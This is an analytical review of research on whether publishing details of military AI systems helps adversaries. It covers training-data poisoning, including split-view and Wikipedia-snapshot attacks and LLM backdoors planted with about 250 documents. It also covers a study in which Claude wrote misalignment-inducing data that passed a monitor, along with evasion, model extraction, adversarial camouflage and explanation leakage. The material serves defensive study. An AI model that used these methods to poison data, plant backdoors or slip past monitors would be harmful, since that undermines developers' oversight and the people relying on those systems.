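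Success also depended on leverage, or how much of the data the attacker could alter. The group attacked another system that uses Twitter posts and public databases of software flaws to predict which flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker could post on Twitter but couldn't alter the databases, and succeeded only 6% of the time, even with full knowledge of the model. Another system predicts which organisations will suffer data breaches. Attacks on it succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence few of the features, and 63% of the time when the attacker had more influence.

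StingRay causes single targeted errors, and these models were small by today's standards, so the results may not hold for backdoors or for large language models.

### Datasets that told attackers where to plant the poison

The StingRay study mostly assumed that the poison would reach the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated how it could get there.

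Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, which saves storage and avoids copyright trouble. People training a model download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years later. By then, some owners have let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys one of those domains can choose which picture the next downloader gets from an address the dataset still lists. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different pictures at the same address.

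At 2023 prices, an attacker who spent $60 a year on expired domains could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list hundreds of millions of captioned images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71% of those in LAION-400M, from 2021. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, some of its domains had already expired, because it had taken nearly a year to collect.

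The group bought six domains for each of ten datasets to see whether people still downloaded them. They returned an error message instead of a poisoned image, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Then, on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) without changing any captions. A model trained on the result gave a chosen image the label they wanted 60% of the time. Their attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as explicit succeeded over 90% of the time.

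A second attack exploited the schedule of Wikipedia's snapshots, which developers usually train on and which then came out twice a month. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order, and Wikipedia published live statistics on its progress, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before that moment would stay in the snapshot even if someone reverted it minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits, and they note that Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and bans on abusive users would make shares this high unlikely in practice.

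Neither attack requires any knowledge of the model. The attacker only needs to know where the data comes from or when someone will copy it, and the maintainers published both. These disclosures were unusually precise, however. A government that says its software uses satellite images and social media also discloses its data sources, but it doesn't give the enemy a list of web addresses to buy.

The researchers told the maintainers, and six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. A downloader can recalculate the hash and discard any picture that doesn't match. The researchers also added this check to the most popular downloading program. But the check also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Of 3.3 million pictures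 in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Wikipedia could reduce the risk of poisoning by copying its articles in random order, or by waiting a day before releasing a snapshot so that trusted editors could undo vandalism. By one estimate, copying in random order over 24 hours would protect roughly 90% of articles.

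### How much poison a large model needs

Until recently, researchers usually described poison as a percentage of the training data. This was reassuring for large models, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text to plant. Describing poison this way also fits the results from the crude recogniser above, where the attacker needed nearly ten times as much poison when there were ten times as many clean lorries.

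*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of the backdoors it tested depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained the larger models on more text, as is normal, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. In each poisoned document, a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. They then tested whether the phrase made the finished model produce gibberish.

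The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The number of documents also mattered more than the percentage for a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The group planted another backdoor during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a task. It made a model answer harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well it worked.

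Clean data doesn't dilute the poison, probably in part because clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn what it means. In the crude recogniser, by contrast, every clean lorry pulls the boundary back. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The attacker in these experiments didn't need the model's weights, its architecture or the rest of its training data. Some of the fine-tuning tests used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public interface, which doesn't give customers the weights. But the researchers added the poisoned data themselves. A real attacker would have to get it into the training set, a problem that Carlini and colleagues studied.

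Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one, such as quietly misjudging a certain kind of target, might take more examples. Developers usually train a language model further before release, and the group didn't test whether the backdoors would survive this. When they continued training one model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

An attacker seems to need much more poisoned data to make a model behave worse in general than to plant a backdoor. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. The model became broadly misaligned, meaning it behaved badly on unrelated subjects too, only once the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The experiments kept the size of the dataset fixed, so they don't show whether the share or the number of bad examples mattered.

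Souly and colleagues published their finding but withheld their code and data. They argued that openness favours the defender in this case, because the attacker has to plant the data first and the defender can then inspect it, knowing what to look for. In Swire's terms, publishing the finding was probably information sharing, since developers who judged the danger by the percentage of training data poisoned would otherwise have underestimated it.

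### Poison that gets past inspection

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that this inspection is harder than it sounds. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can sometimes make poison stronger. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that was instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but all were replies to requests from a user called Michael. After this training, the model never answered in German. When they repeated the training with the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name Michael appeared, and never when it didn't.

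They got a similar result with a small image classifier, which is closer to a military recogniser. They put a white patch on 500 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels. In testing, the classifier mistook patched images of these digits for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. When the researchers added 9,000 unpatched images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, the rate rose to 60.5%.

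The explanation they propose is a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts the unwanted behaviour as

*a* × (task present) + *b* × (trigger present)

The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data determines only the sum of their effects, *a* + *b*. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task, so the trigger has little effect on requests about anything else. Clean examples, which contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, push *a* towards zero. The behaviour then has to come from *b*, so the trigger starts to work.

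An army that buys data from contractors might test a delivery by training a model on that batch alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with its own clean data. Testing the complete mixture would be safer. But this attack needs far more poisoned data than Souly's. The German lists were about 5% of the larger dataset, and Clarke and colleagues found that with too few poisoned examples, the attack failed however much clean data they added.

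Poisoning can also depend on inside information. Earlier research found that hidden lessons like the German one pass from one model to another only if both start from the same base model. An enemy planning this kind of attack would therefore want to know which base model a military developer uses. The digits experiment, where the wrong labels are visible in the data, has no such requirement.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude could write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but still pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor it had to get past. An attacker without that access would presumably do worse, so the details of a screening system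 may deserve more protection than the details of the model it protects. Anthropic also describes such monitoring as only one of several defences.

### From laboratory data to military data

The attacks that Carlini and colleagues found don't work against an army that collects its own pictures and keeps them on its own network, because there is no published list of addresses or snapshot schedule to exploit. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, reports that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against systems with normal military protections. But most of the poisoning attacks above don't require such access.

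The data used to train military systems is also not always private. The National Academies committee notes that developers may combine open datasets with data from missions, and that manipulation of the open part can be hard to detect. A decision-support system built on a commercial language model depends on the text that the model's developer collected, much of it probably from the public web. Someone could poison that text without knowing anything about the army that later buys the model, but they would have to choose a trigger that comes up in military use, and the backdoor would have to survive the developer's later training.

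The enemy can also influence private data by appearing in it. According to the committee, an adversary who can't break into computers might still poison training data with camouflage, concealment and deception. It is unclear how well this would work. Like StingRay's attacker, an enemy whose vehicles are filmed doesn't control the labels, which the army's own analysts assign. But StingRay's attacker could change individual pixels, while an enemy on the ground can only paint or move real objects and doesn't know which pictures the army will keep. The enemy therefore has very little leverage, and attackers with little leverage mostly did badly in the experiments on prediction systems.

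A small dataset is also easier to check for poisoned examples. If 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in a recogniser trained on 20,000 pictures, they would make up more than 1% of the data, and analysts could look at every picture. Nobody can read all the text used to train a large language model. However, the figure of 250 comes from language models, and the number needed for thermal images of vehicles might be quite different.

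Retraining weakens these protections. An army that updates its recogniser every week with footage from the front has less time to inspect each picture. Slower updates would reduce the risk of poisoning but leave the recogniser out of date, which the committee calls "an inherent trade-off in retraining with operational data".

Publishing the training data could help an enemy even if nobody tampers with it. The committee warns that an adversary can use exposed training and test sets to find ways to make the system fail. The experiments on FAIL give a rough idea of how much the real training data helps a poisoner who already has similar data. It raised the attack's success rate from between 21% and 29% to 50% for malicious apps, and from between 62% and 69% to 70% for photographs. A government that wants to publish sample images could reduce the risk by choosing ones it didn't use for training,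 though they would still show what kind of data the system was trained on.

None of these experiments used battlefield footage. The committee found that the standard datasets in this research were inadequate for simulating attacks on real operations.

### Defences that still work when the enemy knows about them

Hashing is the clearest case of a defence that can be disclosed with little risk, because an enemy who knows the hash of a picture still can't make a different picture that matches it. Carlini and colleagues recommend a public log of hashes, so that a dishonest maintainer can't give different data to different people. An army could use the same idea to reassure outsiders by publishing a single hash of its whole dataset. Years later, it could show the data to a cleared auditor, who could check that nobody had changed it. The public would learn nothing useful about the pictures from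 the hash. But a hash only shows that data hasn't changed since it was hashed, so it wouldn't reveal that the enemy had staged a scene before the drone filmed it.

Provenance records cover some of what hashing misses. They show where each picture came from, who labelled it and who has handled it since. If an army discovers that a supplier was compromised, it can remove everything that came from that supplier and retrain the model. The National Academies committee wants the Air Force to check the identity and permissions of everyone who accesses training data, as it would for the model itself. An army can safely tell the public that it keeps provenance records, but publishing them would be riskier because they would show the enemy which suppliers and sources to target.

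Another defence that can survive disclosure is to combine sources that an enemy can't manipulate at the same time. An enemy may know that a system compares drone video with satellite radar and still be unable to fake both. Suciu and colleagues suggest this kind of defence because attacks on the malicious-app detector succeeded less often when the attacker could change only some of the features. Similarly, an army can announce that it picks retraining footage at random, as long as it keeps the actual selection secret, much as a cipher's users keep the key secret.

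Screening the training data works less well. One older method removes any example that on its own makes the model noticeably worse. It caught none of StingRay's examples in 97 attacks on the malicious-app detector, because they do harm only in combination. A version that looked for examples affecting the targeted app undid 15% of the attacks. Newer screens use language models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes one that rates a fine-tuning dataset from 0 to 100 on four causes of broad misalignment and flags rows that would contribute to it. The paper prints the instructions given to the model, which lets other researchers check and improve the method but also lets an attacker test poisoned data against it. An army could publish its general approach to screening and keep its exact prompts and thresholds secret, but relying on that secrecy would be unwise given the result with Claude.

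Looking inside the finished model may catch some of what screening misses. In the experiments with 6,000 examples, an internal signal associated with misalignment became active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still behaved normally in tests. Reading that signal requires access to the model's weights, so an army whose contractor won't share them can't use this method.

Backdoors remain the hardest problem because nobody can test every possible trigger. The National Academies committee suggests that testers plant their own backdoor, trigger it, and check whether the software that monitors the system in operation detects the change.

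## Experiments on disrupting a deployed system, with and without inside knowledge

An enemy without access to the training data can still alter the finished system's inputs. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the RAND think tank, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) mention thousands of papers on such attacks published between 2013 and 2020, but complain that researchers often ignore whether the attacks are practical. Experiments can still show how much each secret would help an attacker, as they can with poisoning.

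### How an attacker uses the weights

Researchers who study evasion often limit the size of the change in advance and then look for the most damaging change within that limit:

choose *δ* to maximise *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where no pixel changes by more than *ε*

Here *f* is the model, *x* the picture, *y* its correct label and *ℓ* the loss that training is meant to reduce. A common limit on the change to each pixel is 8 of the 255 steps of brightness, which a person would hardly notice. The attacker uses the same calculus as training, but changes the pixels to increase the loss instead of changing the weights to reduce it.

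Suppose a crude recogniser multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. The enemy has a tank that scores 2 and can change each pixel by 0.03. If the enemy knows the weights, it darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens the rest. This lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, to −1, so the recogniser no longer reports a tank. If the enemy changes pixels at random, the effects mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a roughly similar way.

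The same example shows why an attack can transfer. Say the enemy lacks the weights but has trained a surrogate that gets the sign of the weight right for 60% of the pixels. Then 60% of the enemy's changes lower the total and 40% raise it, so the total falls by 0.6. That is a fifth of the drop an attacker with the weights could cause, but twenty times the drop from random changes. The surrogate only has to be right more often than wrong, so keeping the weights secret weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it.

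### What each secret was worth

Zhang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their model labelled 73% of the photographs correctly before any attack.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 63 | 10% |
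| The architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Hiding everything from the attacker raised the model's score by ten points, but the model was useless either way. Hiding only the weights raised the score by two points. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect the weights and training data first, because an enemy without them has to spend time and money collecting and labeling its own images.

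This test probably understates the value of secrecy in some respects. The attack used a single step along the gradient, and an attacker who has the weights can usually do better with many small steps. The attacker without the training data also had pictures fairly similar to it. When the researchers heavily blurred those pictures to imitate a different sensor, the attack left the model with 20% accuracy instead of 18%. An enemy with no thermal footage might do much worse. The model was small and not very accurate, and the researchers recommend repeating the test on systems the Pentagon uses.

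The researchers tested two defences that depend on secrecy. The first was to train several models on separate parts of the data, deploy one, and replace it with another if the enemy stole its weights. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy fell to 10–12% even when the attacker knew neither the data nor the architecture, compared with 18% for the single model. The second defence scrambled the pixels in a secret order before the model received them. This made attacks much less effective, whatever else the attacker knew, but it cut accuracy in the absence of an attack by 20%, because image models rely on neighbouring pixels.

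If an army's model is a public one with a small part retrained, the public model can also be a good surrogate for attackers, even if the army publishes nothing about its own version. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) warns that weaknesses in the public model would probably survive the retraining, so an enemy could download that model and look for them at leisure. If so, the name of the base model may be more useful to an attacker than a detailed description of the changes made to it. The paper recommends that armies develop several different models for the same task.

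### Copying a model by querying it

An attacker who can send inputs to a model and read the outputs can build a better surrogate. This is easy for the crude recogniser if it reports its exact score. The attacker sends a black picture, then 10,000 pictures that each have a different white pixel. Subtracting the black picture's score from each of the other scores reveals one weight at a time. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of equation-solving on commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

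Neural networks are usually too complicated to solve this way, but an attacker can train a surrogate using the target's answers as labels. Papernot and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017) with an image classifier that the company MetaMind ran online. The classifier mislabeled 84% of the pictures they altered using the surrogate. Later work recovered parts of much larger models exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the final layer, a small part of the model, from two older OpenAI language models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

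A drone gives the enemy few outputs to learn from, but a spy or someone with a stolen account could query a decision-support system. The owner can limit the number of queries per user and watch for unusual ones. Showing only the top answer, without confidence scores, would give a thief less information, but operators need those scores to know when to doubt the system.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

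In most of these experiments, the attacker edits the image digitally. But an enemy on the ground has to print or paint a pattern, and can't choose the weather or where the drone flies. Researchers allow for this by simulating many versions of the scene, with different sizes, angles and lighting, and designing a pattern that works well on average across them.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) carried out one of the first real-world tests from above. They put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars, and filmed the cars from a drone at 60 metres and from the tenth floor of a building. The detector's confidence score for the cars fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level on the side street below the building, and to between 21% and 75% in the car park. Strips on the ground around a car also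 worked, though less well.

The attackers in this test had two large advantages. They had the detector's weights, and Du and colleagues justify this by saying that an enemy might recognise an open-source detector or reverse-engineer a captured one. They also designed each pattern using hundreds of photographs of the same place from the same height. An enemy would rarely know the drone's view so precisely.

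Part of the effect may also have come from putting any large object on a car. In the digital version of the side-street test, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's confidence by 29%, compared with 71% for the designed one. The field test didn't include random patterns. Woo and Lee repeated the digital test in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026). They found that a designed roof pattern cut a standard accuracy score from 56% to 6%, while a random one cut it to 20%. Their field results are the same as Du's, so they aren't a second field test.

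RAND's own field test was less encouraging for attackers. The researchers drove a Jeep with patterns attached around a desert property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They assumed full knowledge of all three detectors, and in digital tests the patterns reduced detection almost to zero. But the printed patterns stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make out the details. The report estimates that at realistic distances an enemy might need patterns the size of football fields. It adds that even a pattern that worked 99% of the time would leave the vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds of video. That assumes each frame is an independent chance to detect the vehicle, which seems to favor the defender, since a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will often fool it in the next.

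Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found a similar problem with distance. In simulation, their pattern fooled a model 69% of the time from 19–30 metres but only 4% of the time from 50–63 metres, and never when the camera was more than 60 degrees from straight overhead. They then printed the pattern and photographed it on two toy cars, where it failed in all 21 trials at simulated heights within the intended range. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, and tests on toy cars don't establish what would happen with a real vehicle. They also found that between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against object detectors came from the mere presence of an object on the car.

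They also found that, in 24 simulated overhead views, a single printable pattern for all vehicles and heights succeeded 42% of the time, while a separate pattern designed for each exact picture succeeded every time. The attacker had the weights in both cases, so the difference came from knowing the view. The height and angle at which drones usually fly may therefore be worth hiding even from an enemy who already has the model. Knowing the view would also explain why Du's patterns, which the group designed for a known height, did better than RAND's.

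Most physical tests assume the attacker has the target model's weights, so they provide little evidence on whether an attack built against one model transfers to another. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker won't know which detector analyses the drone footage, and so needs a pattern that works on many. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that patterns placed around a target, instead of on it, transfer well between aerial detectors.

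Camouflage that covers the whole target also seems to work against detectors it wasn't designed for. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer institute, describes patterns that look much like ordinary military camouflage. The researchers designed them against one detector and tested them on others from the same family. Average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, was about 0.37 lower than with random patterns in the same colours, and the drop ranged from 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the detector. But the people wearing the camouflage were computer-generated, the detectors were all trained on the same public photographs, and changing the colours largely removed the effect.

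*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that camouflage cut average precision from about 90% to 3% on the vehicle detector it was designed to fool. The effects on most other detectors were weaker but still substantial. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) found drops of at least 47% on detectors that the attackers had not used. Its physical test consisted of projecting the camouflage onto small model vehicles and photographing them with a phone.

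An enemy may not need inside knowledge to disrupt a deployed system. RAND compared a sophisticated attack on software that identifies speakers by voice with some very crude ones. The sophisticated attack, designed with full knowledge of a different speech model, reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%. Adding static instead reduced it to 56%, and slightly lowering the sampling rate, which human listeners couldn't detect, reduced it to 32%. In a simulated radar test, placing a cheap metal reflector on each vehicle lowered a detector's accuracy score from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. These crude attacks require no knowledge of the model's weights, though it would help the enemy to know whether the defender had already trained against them.

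*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that hacking an AI system by ordinary means is often more practical than attacking the model mathematically, if the attacker can get in. The National Academies say that strong cyber defence is the first protection against probably most attacks of this kind. An enemy already inside the network could steal the model's weights, but it could also delete its detections.

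### Whether to say that a model is defended

Adversarial training can make a model harder to fool by adding altered pictures, with correct labels, to its training data. A government might want to reassure legislators by announcing that it has done this. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026; first posted November 2025) asked whether even that announcement could help an attacker. They concentrated on transfer attacks because an owner can keep the weights secret and limit queries, while a transfer attacker may need only one attempt.

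Researchers tested nine published attacks on 181 image models, some of which had defences against altered pictures. The attacker crafted the pictures on a surrogate, a stand-in for the target model. Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets misclassified an average of 77% of the altered pictures when the surrogate was also undefended, but only 27% when it was defended. For defended targets, the error rate was 15% with an undefended surrogate and 21% with a defended one. The strength of the surrogate's defence made little difference.

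Earlier studies used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and 17.2 points with a defended one.

Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. The defender decides whether to use a defended model, the attacker decides which surrogate to use, and whatever one side gains the other loses. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the target's error rates were:

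| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate undefended** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Surrogate defended** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces its choice, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. The error rate is then 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the defender chooses the defended one.

If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by being unpredictable. Suppose it uses an undefended model with probability *q*. The expected error rates are

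undefended surrogate: 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*)

defended surrogate: 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*)

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher rate. As *q* rises, the first rate goes up and the second goes down, so the defender does best where they are equal. That happens when 23.32*q* = 6.40(1 − *q*), which gives *q* ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use an undefended surrogate about 5% of the time. Announcing the choice therefore raises the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 extra mistakes in 5,000 pictures.

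An undefended model can sometimes be a good choice because it is more accurate on ordinary pictures. Without any attack, undefended models got 24% of the ImageNet pictures wrong, compared with 28% for defended models. An attacker with a defended surrogate adds more errors to an undefended model than to a defended one, but the undefended model starts from a lower error rate.

The researchers repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose among all the attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

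These numbers are small and come from civilian photographs that the attacker could edit digitally. The experiment also tested the disclosure of only one fact, so revealing the architecture or the training data could do much more harm. The game's rules also meant that disclosure could not help the defender, because a defender who announced its choice had to commit to one of the two options, while a secretive one could still mix them. The 11 cases are therefore not evidence that openness usually does more harm than good.

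### Publishing the odds but not the choice

In this game, the defender could also announce that it uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, without saying when, though Fenaux and colleagues did not test this kind of disclosure. The attacker would gain nothing from this, because both surrogates give an error rate of 36.07% at those odds. This follows from the minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, the defender's best odds limit the damage even if the attacker knows them.

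If the defender revealed the actual choice each time, the attacker would match it every time, and the error rate would rise to 0.215 × 58.16 + 0.785 × 36.41, or about 41.1%. That is five points worse than keeping the choice secret, and also worse than always using a defended model and saying so. Mixing is worthwhile here only if the attacker has less than about a 7% chance of discovering the choice. The choice needs protection even when the method is public, like the key of a cipher under Kerckhoffs's principle.

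The theorem also applies only if the defender has chosen its odds well. If the defender used each kind of model half the time, an attacker who knew this would use an undefended surrogate and cause an error rate of 44.1%. An attacker who guessed wrong and used a defended surrogate would cause only 35.6%. An army rarely knows these error rates for its own system, so it can't be sure that its odds are safe to publish.

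For drones, this could mean choosing at random which model to install on each one. An enemy who recovered a crashed drone would learn which model it had used, but not which model the next drone would use. An army would probably want to mix two good defences with different weaknesses, instead of leaving a fifth of its drones undefended. Fenaux and colleagues suspect this would work better, but they did not test it.

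### Defences that failed when outsiders examined them

The case for openness is stronger when a defence doesn't work as well as its designers think. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. The designers had argued that each defence would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine depended on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

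A defence with an obfuscated gradient makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. Some of the defences used steps similar to rounding, so a tiny change in a pixel usually had no effect on the output and gave the attacker no direction to follow. Others changed the picture at random each time, or used such long calculations that the gradient became extremely large or vanished. The researchers replaced the steps that obstructed the gradient with smooth approximations, averaged over the random changes, and attacked as usual.

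One defence converted pixel values into coarse codes and also used adversarial training. Its designers measured 80% accuracy against an attacker with the model's weights, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training achieved alone. The designers' own results had included a warning sign, because pictures altered using a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one with a surrogate model, unless the attack is failing for some other reason.

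Two other defences made random changes to the picture. The designers of the first thought it was especially important that the attacker couldn't know which changes the system would make. Athalye and colleagues knew only how the system chose the changes, and still reduced its accuracy to zero. The designers of the second had said that a stronger attack would be computationally impossible, but that system's accuracy also fell to zero. Keeping a random choice secret doesn't help if one altered picture fools the system whichever option it chooses.

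The two defences that didn't obfuscate their gradients both used adversarial training, and the researchers couldn't disprove their designers' claims. Under attack, one kept 47% accuracy and the other 15%, so both still misclassified more than half of their inputs.

The paper also lists five warning signs of an obfuscated gradient, including the one above. Other researchers began to treat these as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence can pass this test and still depend on obfuscated gradients, so a checklist can't replace people trying to break the system.

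Athalye and colleagues found errors as large as 50 points, while announcing a defence in the game lowered the score by at most about one point. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they needed detailed descriptions of the defences, and four of the design teams had also published all their code. An enemy could have used the same information. But they found the flaws in research prototypes, before anyone's safety depended on them. Outside testers with full access could find such flaws for an army in secret. Testing by the designers alone would be a poor substitute, since these designers had tested their own defences and persuaded expert reviewers that they worked.

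Athalye and colleagues also recommend that designers state their claims precisely, for example that a model keeps 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access. An army could publish a claim like this after secret testing. An enemy would learn from it roughly how large a change is needed, but not which change to make.

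## Experiments on whether explanations and documentation leak

The explanations and documents that make a system understandable disclose much more than the single fact that a model has a defence. Software calculates some of these explanations directly from the model's weights. Researchers have often tested how explanations of single outputs help an attacker, but they have hardly tested the documents.

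### How software explains an output

A feature-attribution explanation gives each part of an input a number for how much it influenced the output. For a picture, the software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap over the pixels. The simplest version is the gradient:

*φᵢ*(*x*) = ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

This is the same gradient that white-box attackers use to fool a model. For the crude recogniser with 10,000 pixels, each pixel's gradient is its weight, so an attacker who sees this explanation can recover all the weights with one query instead of 10,001.

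LIME and SHAP are explanation methods that don't need the model's gradient. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula that imitates the model near that input. SHAP estimates how much each feature adds to the output, averaged over different combinations of the other features. Anyone who can query a model can run both methods without the owner's help.

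### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

The best-known early result comes from Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They started with a network that has one layer of *h* hidden units between its input and output:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* max(*Aᵢ*·*x*, 0)

Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the gradient stays the same as long as the same units are on. If the gradient differs between two inputs that are very close together, a single unit has probably switched, and the difference between the gradients gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign. A few more queries determine the signs. Recovering the whole network takes roughly *h* log *h* queries. If only the outputs are available, the number of queries also grows with the number of pixels.

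They then tried copying more realistic image classifiers. The attacker had up to 10,000 suitable pictures, could get the model's output and gradient for each, and in the main tests knew the type of network. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the attacker's copy used the other network's type. Averaging the gradient over noisy versions of the picture, which makes heatmaps clearer, gave practically no protection against copying.

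Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They criticize many of these studies for changing several things at once, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement. Isolating the effect of an explanation requires comparing the same attack with and without it. In one of the cleaner comparisons they describe, explanations improved copies of image classifiers by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.

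A more recent experiment found that explanations gave even less benefit to attackers. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately tested the parts of a published attack that uses LIME and SHAP to copy models trained on tabular data, using six datasets and five types of model. Knowing which features the model considered important gave the attacker no consistent advantage over picking features at random. LIME also discloses the ranges into which it sorts each feature, and these raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 points. But by default those ranges are quartiles of background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. The group's own attack used no explanations and still beat the published one by 7 points on data with continuous features.

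This attacker received the model's full confidence scores and knew what type of model it was. The results may not apply to neural networks or heatmaps. Still, an army that withheld LIME's output but kept showing confidence scores might gain very little security.

Counterfactual explanations look riskier. They describe a nearby input that would have produced a different output, for instance that a building would have dropped off a target list if it had sent half as much radio traffic. The enemy could act on that without copying the model. Counterfactuals also make the model easier to copy. Oksuz and colleagues review one study in which 1,000 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time on census data, and another that recovered decision trees exactly.

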